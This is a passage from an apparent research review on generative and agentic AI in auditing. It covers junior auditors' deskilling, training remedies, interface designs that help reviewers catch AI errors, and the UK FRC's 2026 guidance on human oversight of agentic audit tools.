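Holmstrom and Peters have proposed two experiments that would examine the second situation. They start from self-determination theory, the theory that people are motivated by having control over what they do, feeling competent and being connected to others. Generative AI could reduce all three. An auditor who reviews work instead of preparing it has less control, one who cannot follow the tool's reasoning may feel less competent, and one who asks a chatbot her questions talks less to her colleagues.

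In the first experiment, about 120 junior auditors would work on a bank's loan-loss allowance. Half would do the analysis themselves. The other half would watch an AI system do most of it and document the result. Both groups would spend the same time on the task, so working longer could not explain a difference in motivation. They would then answer questions about their motivation and take a short reasoning test.

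The second experiment would involve another 120 auditors, preferably more senior ones. After the same first task, they would assess a different client's allowance without AI. The case contains obvious warning signs and others that appear only when the auditor connects several facts, such as the returns on one type of property and developments in one region. The software would record how long each auditor spent on each piece of information. Before this second task, half of the auditors would rank things that make work rewarding in itself, to see whether that restores their motivation.

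This is a study design, with no results yet. If the prediction holds, AI would harm judgement even on tasks that auditors still do without it, so keeping AI out of difficult estimates would not fully protect a firm. However, the experiments would only measure an effect within the hour, so they would not show whether less motivated juniors learn less over several years.

### Fewer juniors, different work

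Meanwhile, firms are changing what juniors do and how many they hire. ICAEW's *Are businesses expecting too much of AI?* (2026) reports that all the Big Four cut their graduate intake in 2025, by between 6% and 29%. A partner at a mid-tier firm also said that a potential client had told the firm to use more AI and reduce its junior hours and fees. The partner thought this was unrealistic because the tools could not yet replace a junior.

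PQ Magazine's *AI replacing junior auditors* reports that Gareth Davies, head of the National Audit Office, a UK public-sector auditor, told a parliamentary committee that AI will reduce the junior work in a typical audit and affect recruitment. Davies gave the example of checking a figure in the accounts against a supporting document, which auditors can do three times as fast with one tool.

These reports do not establish how many jobs AI has removed, because firms also cut graduate recruitment when business is slow or when they move work abroad. By contrast, Law and Shen found that offices with AI staff employed more junior auditors, but their data end in 2019. How much juniors learn depends less on how many there are than on what work the remaining ones do. A smaller intake could even help if each trainee got more of a manager's time.

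Optimists expect automation to make junior auditors' work more instructive. The University of Waterloo's *How SAF is evolving as automation reshapes the audit profession* (2025) describes research co-led by Krista Fiolleau, who says that juniors now have to interpret more complex data and ask deeper questions from the start. In BDO's *Auditor Proud Day*, a director of the accounting firm predicts that auditors will qualify faster and have more time to develop scepticism. Both claims could be true of juniors with good supervision. But giving juniors harder work does not make them able to do it, and the people who now interpret complex data best mostly learned on simpler data first.

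Training has not clearly filled the gap. Fewer than half of respondents to the Chartered Accountants Worldwide survey had received AI training through their employer, and a course on writing prompts does not teach accountants to recognise a suspicious invoice.

### The firms' reply

Audit firms know about the risk and say they are managing it. Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, including seven audit partners, four auditors or audit managers and two technology specialists. The interviewees' main answers to the risk were that use of the tools is optional, that each tool covers a narrow task, and that firms train their staff. At one Big Four firm, more than 10,000 people in 14 countries used a platform where AI does the first pass of a test, such as one of operating expenses, and an auditor then reviews the work.

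One partner was relaxed about the skills that juniors need for repetitive work, saying that these could become obsolete and that juniors were learning plenty of technical skills instead. But the partner also described a dilemma, because both the auditor and the AI need experience of the manual work. If firms give the AI tasks that require a lot of judgement, the partner said, auditors will lose experience of those as well.

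The reply is somewhat persuasive, because a narrow tool leaves more practice to the auditor than a broad one, and Seethamraju and Hecimovic observed no loss of competence. They add that a loss may become visible only when tools are more powerful, and that their informants' optimism needs checking against other evidence.

Optional use looks like a temporary protection that will tend to disappear as the tools improve. Another partner explained that the firm leaves tools optional for years because it keeps finding situations they can't handle, and becomes ready to require them once they can. The tools' narrow scope may not last either, since EY announced after these interviews that it expects AI to support audits from end to end by 2028.

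Training is the longest-established remedy, and AccComp had it. FAMSyst came with vendor courses, an in-house expert and on-screen explanations, but nobody needed the training for their routine work while the system was running, and staff could not do that work once the system was gone.

### Remedies and their evidence

Simulated cases are probably the best-supported remedy. Thomson Reuters Institute's *How accountants learn judgment in the age of AI* proposes replacing learning "by osmosis" with deliberate, simulation-based training. It presents no results of its own, but the proposal gets some support from Arnold and colleagues' study, in which novices learned from re-enacted client engagements. Workshops on example cases were also part of AccComp's recovery, although the firm tried so many things at once that nobody can tell which of them worked. In a simulation, unlike a real audit, the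 trainer knows the answer and can tell the trainee straight away, but simulations are less good at reproducing difficult client behaviour, such as a finance director's evasiveness.

Periodic manual work means doing some real cases without the software, perhaps one client in ten. AccComp's accountants relearned their job by working manually. One of them called checking tax figures in Excel painstaking, but said it made the whole process clear. This supports using manual work to restore skills when people have an urgent reason to learn, but it is weaker evidence that manual work prevents skill loss while the software is running and the exercise looks like a waste of time. Manual work may also do little without supervision, since those of Carrasco's students who worked by hand with no one senior in the room gained nothing measurable from it.

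Rotation would move people between tasks, or pass the role of in-house expert around, so that the firm doesn't lose the knowledge when one person leaves. AccComp's mistake of relying on one key user is a good argument for rotation, but it isn't evidence that rotation works. Moving people too often could also leave a firm with many accountants who each know only a little about fixed assets.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues leave the design of remedies to future research, but they offer managers a practical shortcut, which is to watch for warning signs in the three parts of the work instead of trying to measure skill directly. A manager could ask an accountant where a figure came from. After the software had gone, the head of the unit at AccComp asked this and was told that the figures came from the software's report.

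All of these remedies take up hours that AI was supposed to save, while the benefit comes years later and possibly to another employer. A client that wants fewer junior hours is unlikely to pay for a trainee to redo by hand what a tool has already done. A firm that takes the remedies seriously would have to treat the time as a training expense and protect it during the busy season.

### What a decisive study would measure

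A convincing study would test accountants without AI before their firm introduces a tool and again some years later, and would test similar accountants who did not get the tool on the same dates. The effect of the tool is then

effect = (change in unaided score with the tool) − (change in unaided score without it)

The following scores are invented, and give the share of planted errors that people find in a file without help.

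| Group | With the tool | Without the tool | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced auditors | 75% → 70% | 75% → 76% | −6 points |
| Trainees | 40% → 52% | 40% → 64% | −12 points |

In this example, the experienced auditors get worse, and a firm that tested them regularly would notice. The trainees are harmed more, but a firm could not see this in its own records. They improve by 12 points, which would probably please their managers, and it can be seen only from the comparison that they would otherwise have improved by 24.

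The test should cover the skills a reviewer still needs, rather than speed at adding up a ledger. It should include errors of omission like AccComp's missing depreciation differences, where the auditor has to know that a step exists, and estimates for which she has to explain why an assumption looks wrong. Researchers should also have participants review AI output that contains errors, since people might do worse alone and still supervise the tool well. A third group that used the tool but also did regular manual cases would test that remedy.

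Ideally, the researchers would randomly choose which offices get the tool first. Few firms would agree to that, but many already introduce software office by office, and a firm could delay some offices by a year at little cost. The firm would also have to let outsiders test its staff and publish the results, which it may be reluctant to do because it sells its staff's competence. The opportunity is shrinking because researchers will have no comparison group once every trainee has learned with AI.

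## Which designs make human review of AI output work?

A reviewer who has kept her skills still needs to know where to apply them. When a junior is out of her depth, her working paper often has gaps or a vague conclusion, and an experienced manager knows to look there. Farrell (2026) points out in *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send* that AI output looks excellent throughout, which makes the weak parts much harder to find. Designers have responded by changing what the reviewer sees, when she sees it and what she has to do before approving it. A good design leads her to reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting much more of the right advice.

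### Recording an estimate first

The software can hide the AI's answer until the auditor has written down her own. Suppose she gives a downturn a 30% weight and the AI then shows 20%. She now has to explain the difference. If she had seen the 20% first, she might have thought it reasonable and accepted it.

Her estimate is most useful if its errors are unrelated to the AI's. Suppose she and the AI each typically miss the right allowance by £10 million, with no tendency to go high or low. If she averages the two figures, then

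typical error of the average = £10 million × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With unrelated errors (ρ = 0), the average typically misses by £7.1 million. With closely related errors (ρ = 0.8), it misses by £9.5 million, so the second opinion adds very little. An auditor who has already seen the AI's figure, or who works from the same outdated property valuations, is likely to share its mistakes. Professionals can overlook this. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists treated their own information and the AI's predictions as independent. They also gave the predictions too little weight, and on average the AI did not improve their performance.

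*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the study usually cited on cognitive forcing in AI-assisted decisions. In its experiment, 199 online workers saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestions and explanations immediately. Others had to answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them.

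| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice, but barely changed overall accuracy. The averages imply that people did slightly worse with the steps when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72% without them. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a forcing step raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. This calculation is too rough to set a firm's policy, and a missed misstatement is usually worse than an unnecessary check. Still, it suggests using the step for difficult estimates and not for expense codes that the AI nearly always gets right.

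The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment cannot show that writing down an answer works better than waiting 30 seconds. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also tended to handle wrong advice better when they liked and trusted the system less, which is a problem for firms that choose software based on what staff like. On the stricter measure, which also required participants to choose the right replacement, the steps clearly helped only people who enjoy demanding thinking. The participants were laypeople choosing food in a 15-minute session, without the pressure of finishing an audit.

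### Questions about the AI's plan

AI tools increasingly show a plan before or alongside a draft, and a reviewer can approve a bad plan as easily as a bad answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 online participants review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumption behind each step of the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions. For an audit plan, the first kind of question might be whether a test of sales assumes that the sales ledger is complete.

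Participants who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend that approach. But the difference was significant only in comparison with the "what if" group, not with the group that had no questions. In the statistical model that adjusts for participants' characteristics, by contrast, the odds of an accurate review in the assumptions group were less than half those in the group with no questions. These results give little support for adding such questions to audit software. Participants' opinions were no better a guide, since they considered the "what if" questions more helpful.

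### Explanations

In the meal experiment, explanations did not serve their purpose of letting the reviewer see where the AI went wrong. When the AI was wrong, people with an explanation chose the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no AI. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely work through each explanation and treat its presence as a general sign that the system is competent.

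Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006), in *The Differential Use And Effect Of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, found that experts also followed an expert system's recommendation more closely when they used its feedback explanations, and more closely still as they used them more. That is good if the recommendation is sound. The audit managers studied by Commerford and Holman also gave AI evidence more weight after a detailed memo, and that evidence was sound. Neither result shows that explanations help a professional reject a bad recommendation.

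Explanations have worked better as teaching material, as with the novices trained by Arnold and colleagues. A firm could therefore give trainees and managers different formats. A trainee might see an explanation of why an overdue loan belongs in Stage 2, while her manager sees the disputed assumption and the evidence against it. No comparable study has tested the manager's format.

### Confidence scores

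A reviewer can use a confidence score to decide where to spend her time, provided that the score is calibrated. If a system marks 1,000 expense classifications as 80% certain, about 800 should be right. A firm can check this by having someone classify a sample independently, but this check doesn't work for a loan-loss allowance, which has no known correct figure.

Language models make the problem worse by producing plausible percentages on request. Huang and colleagues warn that neither a model's stated confidence nor the probability it assigns to each word is evidence of calibration. They would replace an untested percentage with a list of missing information, unresolved assumptions and facts that would change the recommendation. Unlike "82% confident", a note that the bank has not confirmed the new loan tells an auditor what to follow up.

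Even a sound confidence score helps only if people act on it. In the meal experiment, a group that saw the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low did not perform significantly differently from the group that saw only explanations. In Choi and Xie's bookkeeping data, experienced accountants heeded low scores more than juniors did. These data come from real accountants at work, but they cannot show that the scores caused the interventions.

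### Links from claims to sources

If each claim in an AI draft links to its source, a reviewer can check the claim in seconds. This check exposes references that do not exist, and would have caught the invented ones in Deloitte's Australian report. The reviewer is less likely to notice when a real source supports a slightly different claim.

Huang and colleagues took 18 figures from the 2024 annual reports of HSBC, Barclays and Standard Chartered, which total 1,406 pages. They gave a search program each figure with its label, year and unit. The program ranked the original page first for 13 figures and in the top three for all 18. For three of the other five, the page ranked first showed the same balance, so a reviewer might reasonably have accepted it.

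For one of the others, the target was a £36 million allowance for Stage 1 loans in Barclays' UK mortgage business. The program's first choice was a page on which £36 million was the total of a different adjustment, whose Stage 1 portion was only £7 million. The figure, year, unit and business all matched, so a reviewer who clicked the link and saw "36" would have confirmed the wrong fact. Huang and colleagues conclude that a link should identify the exact row and column as well as the page.

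Two human checkers also compared the 18 references with the reports, and they recorded at least one mismatch or uncertainty in 16 of their 36 checks. Nobody established which of these doubts were justified, but the result suggests that even tracing a number to a table takes some care. Links lead only to documents the AI used, so an auditor who follows them will not find a bank letter that the AI missed. Nobody in this work measured whether links help reviewers catch more errors, or how often reviewers open them.

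### When teachers override a machine

Greek teachers in an experiment let many errors stand even though they had the evidence on the screen. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the study, which was preregistered, meaning that the researchers filed their plan in advance. They gave 1,339 working teachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and randomly assigned them to read that the grade came from a colleague or from an AI system.

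The suggested grade was always wrong. A list beside it marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could easily work out the fair grade. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers, which made the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade.

| Average distance from the fair grade | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as AI |
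|---|---|---|
| Suggestion 3 points too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Suggestion 3 points too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected a harsh grade less when they believed an AI had produced it. The gap in the raw averages was about 14%, and 22% after adjusting for teachers' characteristics and location. The AI label made no significant difference to how much they corrected lenient grades.

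The suggestion itself also mattered more than its label. A teacher who left the 5 in place would have been three points off, and on average, roughly half to two thirds of that error remained, regardless of who was said to have made the suggestion. Putting the evidence beside the answer was therefore not enough for a full correction, even with experts doing a familiar task.

Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the AI effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. This explanation is shaky, because they also report that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both situations. The finding on who deferred is more useful to an audit firm. The effect was clear among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. A firm's keenest AI users may therefore not be its best reviewers.

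Auditors behaved differently in the Heartland case. Commerford and colleagues found that they gave too little weight to a strict AI estimate, even though it was sound, and accepting it meant a dispute with the client. The teachers faced no such pressure, and keeping a grade that was too low would have pleased nobody. Together, the two studies suggest that a reviewer's willingness to override AI depends partly on who would object to the result, which interface design cannot change.

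### Warnings about AI error

A warning is the easiest design to implement. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings with an invented medical task in which people classified tissue samples by their main colour. The AI was right about most samples but always wrong about one type. Participants then continued without the AI.

In the first experiment, 175 students classified samples, partly with help from an AI. While using the AI, those who had read that it was wrong 20% of the time misclassified 13% of the problem samples. The rate was 20% among those who had read that it was right 80% of the time, and 29% among those who had read nothing about its accuracy. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the risk of error rather than accuracy, but the difference between those two messages was not statistically significant. The group that read about errors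 did clearly better than the group that read nothing, but only in the later AI-assisted trials, as the uninformed group came to follow the AI more.

In the second experiment, some of the 198 online participants read a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. They misclassified about 17% of the problem samples while using the AI, compared with about 30% for the other participants. When both groups then worked without the AI, the rates were about 14% and 28%. Some people had evidently learned the AI's mistake and kept making it. An accountant could likewise learn to misclassify one kind of lease if her software always did so.

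In the first experiment, there was no sign that the warning message made people do worse on samples the AI had classified correctly, which is an advantage over the forcing steps. But in the third experiment, people who received a warning and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

These participants also had a simple rule for spotting a wrong answer, and they read the message minutes before they needed it. An auditor who sees "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of her screen every day for a year will probably stop noticing it. A warning about a known weakness, shown when it applies, seems more promising. For instance, when she opens a sales contract, the software could display a warning that the tool often misses side agreements. These experiments did not test that kind of warning.

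### Letting the auditor supply input

Some designs are meant to stop auditors rejecting good advice. One lets auditors choose part of the AI's input, such as a growth rate, so that they feel some control over the answer. Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues (2024), in *Control issues*, studied how this affects auditors' reliance on AI. According to Huang and colleagues, the effect depended on the auditors' external locus of control, the tendency to believe that outside forces decide what happens to them. A firm therefore cannot expect all its staff to respond the same way.

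Auditor input can also make the AI's output a weaker check on management, which a measure of reliance would not detect. If the auditor gives the AI management's growth rate, the AI's valuation is no longer independent of management. It may also look more convincing to her because she helped to produce it. Firms could reduce this risk by letting her vary the assumption and compare the results, while keeping one version that uses only the firm's own data.

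### Planted errors

A firm can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by adding known errors to the AI output they review. Researchers often use this method to compare review designs. Its routine use on working reviewers is still mostly a proposal, but the numbers look promising.

Suppose a manager reviews 400 AI classifications a month, of which 8 contain planted errors, and she catches 6. Her catch rate appears to be 75%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 97%. If she has caught 72 out of 96 after a year, the range narrows to about 65% to 83%. The firm can then estimate how many real errors got past her:

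errors missed = real errors caught ÷ catch rate − real errors caught

If a reviewer caught 75% of the planted errors and 60 real ones, there were probably about 80 real errors in total, and she missed about 20. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. People tend to plant the kinds of errors they already know about, so the estimate of missed errors will often be too low. The firm should also count how often she changes a correct classification, or it will reward reviewers who reject everything.

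Besides measuring reviewers' performance, planted errors could give them quick feedback, because they get the answer the same day. Auditors usually lack such feedback, which, together with payment, helped the puzzle-solvers in Shaw and Nave's study. However, the firm has to remove every planted error before the figures go any further, since a forgotten one becomes a real misstatement. Reviewers may also resent the test, or start looking for obvious planted errors instead of reading the file.

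### A scheme for dividing the work

Most of these designs treat all AI output alike. In November 2026, Huang and colleagues proposed matching the review to the work. Their Cognitive Decomposition for Accounting Judgment sorts each piece of work by stage and by whether its criteria are already fixed. The second criterion is the same distinction between recomputing and weighing that applied to the loan-loss allowance. Huang and colleagues suggest who should lead in each of the eight combinations.

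| Stage | Information-intensive work | Evaluative work |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | AI helps to extract data, and a person checks that nothing is missing | A person leads, because choosing evidence requires context |
| Analytical synthesis | AI leads and a person verifies | AI offers candidates, and a person selects and defends one |
| Evaluative judgement | AI structures the analysis, and a person gives the opinion | A person leads, and AI argues against her |
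| Professional communication | AI drafts, and a person sets the tone and signs | A person writes, and AI helps with format and citations |

A firm has to meet five conditions before it tries letting AI lead. The criteria and main assumptions must be fixed. The AI must have authorised access to the sources and a list of the evidence that matters. The version of the tool being used must have passed a local test on the task. Someone must be able to check the AI's links and calculations independently, and a responsible reviewer must be available to settle exceptions. A firm that does not know whether it meets a condition should assume that it does not.

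The second part of the proposal, the Adaptive Collaboration Protocol, sets the order of steps for important judgements. The accountant first records her own estimate, then sees the AI's output with its sources, verifies it, and documents a conclusion. "Adaptive" means only that the division of work varies with the task. The system does not learn from results.

Huang and colleagues tested whether people could apply the sorting scheme consistently. Two people, who described themselves as an accountant and an audit manager, independently coded 20 constructed cases. They agreed on the stage in all 20 and on the kind of demand in 18. In the 14 cases that both coders said contained a single piece of work, Cohen's kappa for demand was 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But both coders assigned the whole case to one of the table's two columns in only 12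 of the 20 cases, and in one of those 12 they chose opposite columns.

This test measured coding agreement, not whether judgement improved. Two people can agree that a decision is evaluative even if the table's advice on how to make it is bad. Huang and colleagues describe the allocations as untested hypotheses, and no accountant has yet used the protocol in an experiment.

### One going-concern decision

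Huang and colleagues outline what a going-concern record might contain, which an invented example can illustrate. A parts manufacturer has £3 million in cash and expects to generate another £4 million before a £12 million bank loan falls due in nine months. It will be £5 million short unless it can refinance. The bank has already sent a default notice because the company broke a condition of the loan. The finance director has emailed the auditor to say that a new loan is nearly agreed. The auditor has to decide whether there is a material uncertainty about the company's survival, which the company would then have to disclose in its accounts.

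Before the software shows any AI advice, she writes that there is a material uncertainty and that she is 75% confident. She gives the shortfall and the default notice as her reasons. She adds that the email expresses a hope, and that a signed loan agreement would change her mind.

The AI then recommends making no disclosure. It has calculated the shortfall correctly, but its draft treats the new loan as agreed and links that claim to the email. A separate panel lists the signed agreement as missing from the file.

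At the verification step she rates her agreement with the recommendation from 1 to 7, lists evidence that only she or only the AI used, and notes where their reasoning differs. She opens the email, finds no commitment from any lender, and rates her agreement at 2. She notes that the AI ignored the default notice. She can also ask the AI to reconsider on the assumption that nobody has agreed to lend. If it changes its recommendation, she still has to check the new reasoning against the file, because a model may change its answer after a bad objection as readily as after a good one.

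Her final record keeps the first estimate, the AI's original advice, her objections and how she dealt with each. She may resolve an objection, accept a weakness and state why, or withhold her conclusion until the bank replies. The partner can then tell that the decision depended on an uncommitted loan, which would be hard to see from a polished memo.

The same sequence can easily become a formality. By her sixth client of the week, she might copy last year's conclusion into the estimate box, cite the forecast as her evidence, and write "none" under differences. Software can check that she completed every field in the right order, but not that she thought about any of them. One of Huang and colleagues' test records passed their checker even though the figure requested in its text differed from the one identified in its data fields. Her estimate may not be independent either. If she relied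 on an AI summary of the board minutes on Monday, the AI had already influenced her view before she recorded it on Wednesday.

The sequence can also make her less likely to correct a mistake. Suppose she overlooks the default notice and first writes that there is no material uncertainty, but this time the AI finds the notice and recommends disclosure. Because she has already signed an opinion and given a confidence figure, she might defend them by reasoning that the bank has always waived such breaches. If she had seen the AI's advice first, she might have accepted it and been right.

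Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but their proposed trial would not measure it, because every participant would record an estimate first. A firm could ask the auditor to write down the evidence and open questions instead of a conclusion, so that she has less to defend. It would also help if managers did not treat a change of mind as an error. Both ideas need testing against the original version, on cases where the auditor's first view is wrong and on cases where the AI is wrong.

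### Ranking the designs

The designs below are ranked by the strength of evidence that they help people catch AI errors without rejecting much more correct output. Warnings come first because they helped in three experiments with no visible loss of accuracy, though they are unlikely to be the most powerful design in a real audit. Recording an estimate shares second place with the other forcing steps because the main experiment could not separate their effects. Explanations have more evidence from professionals than warnings or forcing steps do, but most of it concerns learning or greater reliance.

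| Rank | Design | Evidence on catching AI errors | Tested on accountants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warnings about error | Fewer wrong answers accepted in three experiments, but more errors than without AI | No: students and online participants |
| 2 | Own estimate first, waiting, advice on request | Better results when the AI was wrong, no overall gain | No: online workers |
| 3 | Confidence scores | Experienced staff intervened more at low scores, with no proof of cause | Yes, in field data |
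| 4 | Explanations | Little help against wrong advice, and more reliance among experts | Yes, but for learning and for reliance on sound advice |
| 5 | Questions about the AI's plan | Raw and adjusted results conflict | No: online participants |
| 6 | Auditor supplies input | None, since the study concerns reliance | Yes, with an effect that varies by person |
| 7 | Links to sources | Search tests and reference checks only | Not as an aid to review |
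| 8 | Routine planted errors | None as a regular test of reviewers | No |
| 9 | The full four-step protocol | None | Only the sorting scheme, by two coders |

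## How oversight changes when AI acts instead of advising

Asking an accountant to record her own estimate, or to wait before seeing the AI's answer, works only if she looks at each case. Once AI posts entries by itself or runs a whole procedure, she never sees most cases, so she has to decide which ones to look at and whether the system as a whole is working.

### From one entry to a whole procedure

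Suppose a company pays £12,000 in January for a year's insurance and should spread the cost over the year at £1,000 a month. Advisory software suggests this, and an accountant accepts or changes it. More automated software posts the entry overnight, and it stands unless the accountant reverses it. An agent could run the whole month-end. It would collect the invoices, post them, match them to the bank statement, spread the insurance and draft a note on why costs rose. The accountant would receive the note and a list of items the agent could not settle.

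| What the AI does | What the reviewer examines | What she is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests an entry | Each entry | A plausible wrong suggestion |
| Posts the entry unless someone stops it | Exceptions and a sample | A confident error outside both |
| Runs the procedure | Results, selected steps and the process | An early mistake that later steps build on |

If an accountant is away for a week, entries the AI suggests wait for her approval, but entries it posts automatically go into the books while she is away. Her questions also change, from whether a particular invoice is a prepayment to whether the agent received every invoice, whether anyone has changed its instructions since last month, and whether £40,000 of prepayments is believable for a company of this size.

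### Reviewing 10,000 postings

Suppose the software makes 10,000 postings a month and gets 98% of them right, so 200 are wrong. An accountant who spends 30 seconds on each posting would need 83 hours to check them all, about half her working month. The software can instead send her only the 500 postings with the lowest confidence scores, which take about 4 hours to check. If those 500 contain 120 of the errors and she catches 80% of them, she fixes 96. The 24 she misses and the 80 she never sees stay in the books, for a total of 104 errors.

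| What she checks | Hours | Errors fixed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 500 postings chosen at random | 4 | 8 | 192 |
| The 500 least confident postings | 4 | 96 | 104 |
| All 10,000 | 83 | 160 | 40 |

The table assumes she always catches 80% of the errors she sees and never spoils a correct entry. The difference between its two middle rows comes entirely from the confidence scores. If the scores carried no information, reviewing the 500 least confident postings would be no better than reviewing a random 500.

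Since nobody has looked at the other 9,500 postings, the firm also needs a random sample of them. A sample of 200 takes less than two hours and contains one or two of the 80 remaining errors on average. But the chance that it contains none is roughly

(1 − 80/9,500)^200 ≈ 18%

If she also misses one error in five, the chance that she reports a clean sample rises to about 26%. Even if the sample contains no errors, she cannot rule out about 140 errors among the 9,500 at the usual 95% confidence level.

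Every error has the same weight in these counts. A £2 million sale recorded in the wrong year matters far more than 103 taxi fares in the wrong account, so the firm should also send large and unusual postings to a person, even when the software's confidence is high.

### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

Better software leaves fewer errors, but each one is harder for the reviewer to find. Suppose that 80% of wrong postings look odd to her, and so do 4% of correct ones. Among the 500 flagged postings, she would catch 96 real errors and raise about 15 false alarms, so her suspicions would be right 86% of the time. Among the 9,500 unflagged postings, she would catch 64 real errors and raise about 377 false alarms, so her suspicions would be right about one time in seven. If the software were right 99.9% of the time, checking all 10,000 postings would catch 8 real errors and raise about 400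 false alarms.

For each false alarm, she emails a colleague who turns out to have been right. After a few dozen, she will probably start to let minor oddities pass, and her catch rate will fall below 80%. This is complacency, but also a fairly sensible response to what she has seen.

She also loses practice, as the accountants at AccComp did. With software that is right 99.9% of the time, she would find about one error in every ten hours of checking, and might forget what errors look like. Planted errors could help, because she would see errors more often without the books becoming less accurate.

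### The UK regulator's guidance

The UK's audit regulator, the FRC, addressed these problems in its March 2026 *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, which is for the central technical teams that develop audit firms' tools and methods. The guidance defines a human in the loop as a person who directs, authorises or reviews what a system does or produces while it is running.

With an ordinary generative tool, the auditor prompts each action and reviews it as appropriate. With an agentic tool, she may set the goal, provide information and check the work only at certain control points. She can therefore be "in the loop" without seeing most of what the agent does. The FRC uses "review" for checking final outputs and "oversight" for what she does while the agent works, such as checking an intermediate result or authorising the next action.

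The guidance covers three kinds of risk to audit quality: the AI's output may be deficient, people may misuse sound output, or the firm's methodology may allow an approach that does not meet auditing standards.

Deficient output gets the most attention. A language model can invent, omit or distort information, reason badly, or contradict itself. In an agentic system, a model often acts as the orchestrator, which interprets the goal, plans the work and combines the results, so a mistake by the orchestrator can affect everything that follows. The goal can also drift as the system repeatedly compresses its instructions to save space. Small errors may grow as one component processes another's output. People can also cause deficient output by giving a vague instruction, uploading an outdated memo or approving the wrong step at a control point.

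The FRC illustrates misuse with a tool that finds and summarises leases in a set of contracts. An auditor who mistakes the output for a complete summary of the contracts may never look for other obligations that the company should have provided for. The methodology risk arises partly because AI can examine every item in a population but may give less conclusive evidence about each one than a traditional test would, so a firm could overestimate how much the procedure has shown.

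Firms can reduce the risk of deficient output in four ways:

- **System design and development.** Designers can split a task into smaller steps, have one model criticise another's work, and put checks early in the process, before errors multiply.
- **Certification.** The firm tests a tool for a particular use before releasing it, on ordinary, unusual and deliberately difficult cases. It may test again after an update.
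- **Staff education and governance.** Auditors learn when to use the tool and what it tends to get wrong. The firm may restrict them to prompts written by specialists.
- **Human review and oversight.** Reviewers need enough expertise to recognise a deficiency. They may form their own view to compare with the output, such as their own list of the main risks.

If an AI tool performs well in testing and staff know how to use it, a firm may review its output less extensively. The firm may even accept a higher risk of deficient output if it expects the AI procedure to leave a lower overall risk of a wrong audit opinion than the alternatives would.

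The guidance shows how this could work in two hypothetical examples, one generative and the other partly agentic.

| | Summarising board minutes | Selecting contracts to test |
|---|---|---|
| Type of tool | Generative | Partly agentic, within a workflow that people designed |
| Output | A summary that cites the minutes | A risk score for each contract, and a sample of those above a threshold |
| What the auditor reads | The summary and the minutes themselves | The contracts in the sample |
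| When she steps in | After the tool has finished | When the tool refers a doubtful point to her, and when she checks that the selection fits what she knows of the company |
| Main basis for confidence | Her own reading | Design and testing before release, plus referrals |

In the first example, the firm considers whether a more complex system might let auditors skip reading the minutes, but decides that current models may not be consistent enough. In the second, the firm does not require anyone to check each of the AI's contract classifications. The model looks for terms such as refunds and bonuses, assesses harder questions such as when control of the goods passes to the customer, and flags uncertain cases for human judgement.

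The contract tool raises the same problem as the 9,500 postings. If the model misses an unusual refund clause and gives the contract a low score, testing the high-scoring contracts is unlikely to reveal the mistake. The model will refer the clause to the auditor only if its output indicates uncertainty. The FRC expects auditors to stay alert for signs of problems in the contracts not selected for testing, and other revenue tests may catch some of the mistakes. Testing a random sample of low-scoring contracts would provide more direct evidence, but the example does not include this step.

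ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) calls the guidance a world first for audit regulators. Daniel Clark, who chairs the institute's Technology Faculty Board, welcomes its structure but was disappointed to find automation bias "buried in just a single paragraph" on page 35. He sees automation bias as a long-term risk to professional judgement.

The guidance mentions automation bias elsewhere, including in its passages on control points, review and oversight, but only briefly, so Clark is right about how little space it gets. The FRC tells firms to teach staff strategies for avoiding automation bias without explaining what those strategies are. It also lists the erosion of human expertise as an organisational risk but leaves it out of scope. This omission is serious because a firm that reduces review because test results are good also gives its auditors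 less practice. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, adds that smaller firms lack the specialist teams the guidance assumes and rely heavily on outside suppliers.

### Agents now at work

KPMG has publicly gone furthest in having AI do audit work. In 2026 it had about 100 agents review a real company's financial statements while its human audit team did the same work. The Irish Times' *AI asked 'better questions' than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026) describes this as the firm's first AI-based audit of a UK-listed company, a member of the FTSE 250. *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, as saying that the AI went "deeper" than the human team and at times asked "better questions".

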